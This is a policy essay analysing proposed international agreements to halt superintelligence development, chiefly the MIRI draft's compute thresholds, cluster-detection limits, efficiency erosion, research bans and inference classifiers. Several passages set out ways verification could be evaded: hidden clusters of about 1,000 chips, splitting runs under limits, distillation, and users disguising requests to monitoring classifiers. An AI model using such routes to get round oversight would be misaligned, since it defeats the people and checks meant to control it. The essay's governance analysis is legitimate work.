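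## Agreements that limit frontier training and leave small-scale use unverified

Some proposed agreements restrict the creation of more capable models but let people keep running existing ones, without trying to monitor what someone does on a single computer. The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for MIRI. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect it to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Preventing fraud, hacking and other misuse of existing models is secondary to that aim, which explains much of what the draft leaves unrestricted.

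### The limits in the MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. Its main limits concern training and hardware:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance declaration, approval and monitoring |
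| Any training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Running an existing model | Any | Allowed; monitors in declared facilities check that it is not training |

A training run here means any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would examine the code and data at the site, and either country could refuse permission. The run could use only methods on an approved list, which would exclude newly invented algorithms. A technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

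States would have 120 days to move clusters larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory is about that size, so the limit would not affect most household and personal use.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly stop people from using those models, but that states can prevent large modifications to them.

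Substantial modifications remain legal. The $125 fine-tuning job described earlier uses about 1/240 of the compute at which monitoring begins, and the small reinforcement-learning run uses less than a fifth of it. Someone with enough hardware could train Kimi K3 on 16 billion tokens without telling anyone, or on 160 billion with the inspectors' approval. The people in all three test cases could fine-tune and run their models without exceeding any of these limits.

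### What 16 chips could do

Scher and colleagues chose the numbers so that hardware outside declared facilities would be too slow to break the ban on large training runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of each chip's maximum speed, or 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second:

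10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

At that rate, the same chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days and 10^22 in about a week. At the more cautious rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need nearly five years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Larger clusters are faster but easier to find. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' own view of how hard that would be:

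| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 730 days | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably relatively easy |

Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to fail at 10,000 chips, 625 times the limit of 16. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It accepted this because it prioritized keeping the training limits low over making them easy to check. It adds that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and might be discovered before it finished.

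A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is a more serious problem. It could exceed the strictest training limit in 12 days, yet it is a tenth of the size that satellites can usually detect. The draft provides for inspections of suspicious sites and would require the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But someone would first have to suspect the site, and the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection.

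The limits also apply to each run separately, so negotiators would need a rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Otherwise a developer could train an old model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, stop, and start again, staying under the limit each time. MIRI acknowledges that the method of counting operations needs a more precise definition.

### Other designs

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft's thresholds with those of three other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Compute Pause Button" has a single training limit. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also limit how fast a cluster may run. The table converts those speeds into H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each:

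| Proposal | Training: ban above | Training: licence or monitoring above | Cluster: ban above | Cluster: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

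The compute limits in the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. The two proposals with the loosest training limits would be easier to verify, because the clusters they ban are about as large as those existing methods can find. But their licensing rules start at cluster sizes where detection is doubtful.

Unlike the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for post-training modifications that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute they use. This rule is closer to what governments worry about, but an official would have to judge what each modification does, and a verifier would have to know that it had happened.

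In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains the plan's hardware rules. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips in data centres. The plan does not regulate existing laptops and phones. Its designers estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than anyone could assemble secretly.

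Plan A is stricter about publishing weights than the MIRI draft. After 2030, the two governments would stop big companies from training new open-weight models, but would not search for copies of old ones. Such a ban is much easier to enforce than a limit on use, since only a few companies can afford to train these models. In exchange, developers would have to publish their research so that companies elsewhere with enough compute could build comparable models. The essay warns that a government might adopt the ban but drop the requirement to publish research. Anyone with a hidden cluster could also read the published research.

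### The case for accepting the gap

Supporters of these designs can defend the decision to leave small-scale use unverified with four claims:

1. People do only tolerable harm with small-scale use of existing models.
2. New dangerous abilities require large training runs.
3. Verifiers can detect large training runs.
4. Monitoring people's own computers would be wrong or impossible.

How tolerable the harm is depends on when an agreement starts, because every model published before then stays in use. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it considered the best existing models not yet dangerous in the way that concerned it. But it noted that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons. Open models have improved since then. In AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, the best one was only four to seven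 months behind closed models. According to the essay on Plan A, open models would match Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable for fear that it would be used for hacking and terrorism, and Anthropic was voluntarily withholding Mythos from the public.

A supporter can reply that the agreement does not cause this harm, because without it people would have the same published models and, before long, stronger ones. That is a good reason to sign, but it doesn't make the harm tolerable. Scher and colleagues also reject the answer that society will adapt. They argue that defence against some AI-assisted attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be infeasible. Their position therefore depends on existing models being too weak to give decisive help with such an attack.

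Developers can improve a model without a large training run, which casts doubt on the claim that new dangerous abilities require one. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to rule out that developers have used fine-tuning or distillation to get round a threshold. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argued that small, hidden and decentralised models were among the developments challenging rules built around large amounts of compute.

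In response, the MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. This would stop the largest projects but allow about 55 times the compute of the small reinforcement-learning run. MIRI says the effect of post-training and inference on a model's performance is much less certain than that of pre-training. The claim is most plausible for a broad increase in ability, such as a model that outperforms human researchers in most fields, and much less plausible for a narrow skill that an existing model already partly has.

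AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres could make large unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. This is persuasive for sites that inspectors know about, provided they check more than total compute. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking totals alone would not be sufficient against covert development or deployment. Inspectors at known sites also can't see a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, or a network of smaller ones. The best defence of the MIRI draft is that its limit is deliberately low, so a single run slightly above it would produce nothing new.

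Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it would work. Critics could answer that governments already tolerate a lot of monitoring. The essay on Plan A points out that banks see ordinary purchases, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees once debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, Plan A would also use measures short of searching people's computers, such as taxing or capping production or having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

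Redesigned chips would help against secret training, but people could still run published models on hardware they already own, and a chip that cannot train might still run a model. To verify how people use models at home, a government would have to find out what they are running, and none of these milder measures would let it do that. An office server with eight data-centre chips raises fewer privacy concerns, so the moral argument is weaker there. The MIRI draft exempts such servers partly because small clusters get harder to find as the limit falls, and partly because Scher and colleagues think training on so few chips probably poses little risk.

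### How progress erodes a fixed threshold

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less training. Scher and colleagues cite research that puts the reduction at about threefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models each year:

| | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in compute for the same ability | None | 27-fold | 243-fold |
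| A run of 10^22 FLOP is worth | 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| A run of 10^23 FLOP is worth | 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| A run of 10^24 FLOP is worth | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Time for 16 H100s to match the original 10^24 run | 730 days | 27 days | 3 days |
| Cluster that does the work of 10,000 H100s at the start | 10,000 | 370 | 41 |

After a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no declaration would produce a model as capable as one from the largest run permitted at the start. After five years, one gaming card with a third of an H100's speed could in principle train such a model in about five months, if it had enough memory.

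The rate is uncertain. MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster decline. If the compute needed fell fivefold a year, it would fall more than 3,000-fold in five years. But in the 2026 paper on research restrictions discussed below, Scher cites evidence that several of the most important innovations have different effects at small and large scale, so a method that saves a frontier developer a lot of compute might save the owner of 16 chips much less.

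Part of this erosion has already happened. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after it proposed the thresholds, and the draft is now a year old. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP can now train a model about as capable as one that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year ago, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The technical body could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. To hold the ability of permitted models at its original level, it would have to reduce the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. A single H100 could do that much training in 48 days, so verifiers would have to account for individual chips. Lower limits would also not affect models that people had trained legally before the change.

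### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues propose to slow the erosion by restricting research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover new methods of distributed training, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress in one step.

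Verifying a ban on research is harder than verifying a ban on large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". Much of the research that would undermine an agreement could therefore be done on an office server that the agreement leaves unverified.

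Scher lists 28 possible ways to check or support compliance, many of which focus on people. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Governments could interview them, reward informants and offer asylum to those who report secret projects. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. AI programs could screen a company's code for forbidden work and report only violations.

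Inspectors can also spot training methods that nobody had published before the ban by reviewing the code of every large run on monitored chips. Someone can invent a method on a few hidden chips, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so testing and using the method properly takes much more hardware. Code review would not catch a project that also had a large hidden cluster.

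A ban would also discourage research that nobody detects, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10% of the effort, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 1.7-fold in five years instead of 243-fold, and the thresholds would last for decades. The assumption of proportional slowing is crude, since one important discovery could matter more than years of ordinary work. It also ignores research done by AI systems, which a ban would not discourage in the way it would discourage human researchers.

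The restrictions would have serious drawbacks. Officials would have to decide which ideas advance AI too much, often before anyone knew what an idea could do. Scher warns that governments could misuse the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The regime could also end up monitoring thousands of researchers, even if it avoided monitoring homes.

### When running a model is dangerous enough

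The design depends on halting frontier training before someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run. Scher and colleagues write that if such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. The same would apply to a model that could do much of AI research by itself, because it could find the better algorithms that the limit on hardware was supposed to guard against.

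In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. By June 2026, Scher had come to expect that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Interviews and informants would then be much less useful, because a secret project, which now needs both experts and chips, would need only chips if it had a capable enough model.

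Scher's main proposal for this situation is to run automatic classifiers on all AI model inputs and outputs. AI companies already do this to detect some forbidden uses. They could easily add AI research to the list, but it would be harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covered everything. Users could also disguise their requests. Since running a model takes few chips, Scher says the method would give high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters were monitored.

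The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then be far too high, because the two servers needed to run Kimi K3 as published fall within it. To stop a future open model of that size from doing forbidden research, a verifier would have to find pairs of servers, or desktop computers if the model were smaller.

Scher suggests preventing such models from existing or spreading. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, set a maximum score on tests of AI research, and restrict the release of weights. These rules would apply to developers, who are far fewer than users. The rules would have to take effect before the first dangerous model is released, and Scher notes that no current test can establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

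### The 1963 test ban and significant violations

The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which states could not easily check. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent in support of a phased version of their draft. In that version, states would declare clusters of more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, while intelligence agencies improved their methods for finding smaller ones.

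The test ban still allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. But they stopped spreading fallout through the atmosphere, and in 1974 they agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. Although weapons development continued, the test ban was worth having because it prevented one kind of harm.

A limit on frontier training could be worthwhile for the same reason, but the small-scale use it left unverified would be harder to tolerate. Only a few governments could test a bomb underground, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can run a published model. Underground tests also became easier to detect as seismographs improved, while dangerous AI work becomes harder to detect as algorithms improve, because more of it can be done with too little compute for verifiers to notice.

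In later arms-control talks, American officials considered verification adequate if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for them to respond. Small violations could go unnoticed as long as they gave the cheater no important advantage.

For an agreement against superintelligence, a secret run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would matter little by itself, since people can already download models trained with more. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* ban training, would be far more serious. At the rate used above, 1,000 hidden H100s would need 32 years for it, and 10,000 would need more than three. A verifier who could find only the larger cluster would still have time to act. That margin is the main advantage of setting the legal limit so low. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, then after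 five years a run of only 4 × 10^24 FLOP would match what 10^27 achieves now, and the 1,000 chips could finish it in about seven weeks.

Research violations need a different measure, because an important idea can be short enough to write on one page. A single forbidden experiment on an office server would rarely matter. A significant violation might be developing a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, which equals about two years of normal progress. Verifiers would probably learn of the method from an informant, or when someone tried to use it on a monitored cluster.

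The standard is poorly suited to misuse of existing models. Governments would leave one case of fraud or one set of synthetic abuse images to the police, however serious it was for the victims, and would not treat it as a breach of an arms-control treaty. They might regard a large hacking campaign as significant, but they would probably notice the attacks before they found the server behind them. One person using one copy of a model to help make a biological weapon could commit a significant violation. Verifiers would not detect this by monitoring computers, so any warning in time to respond would have to come from other evidence, such as a suspicious order for DNA.
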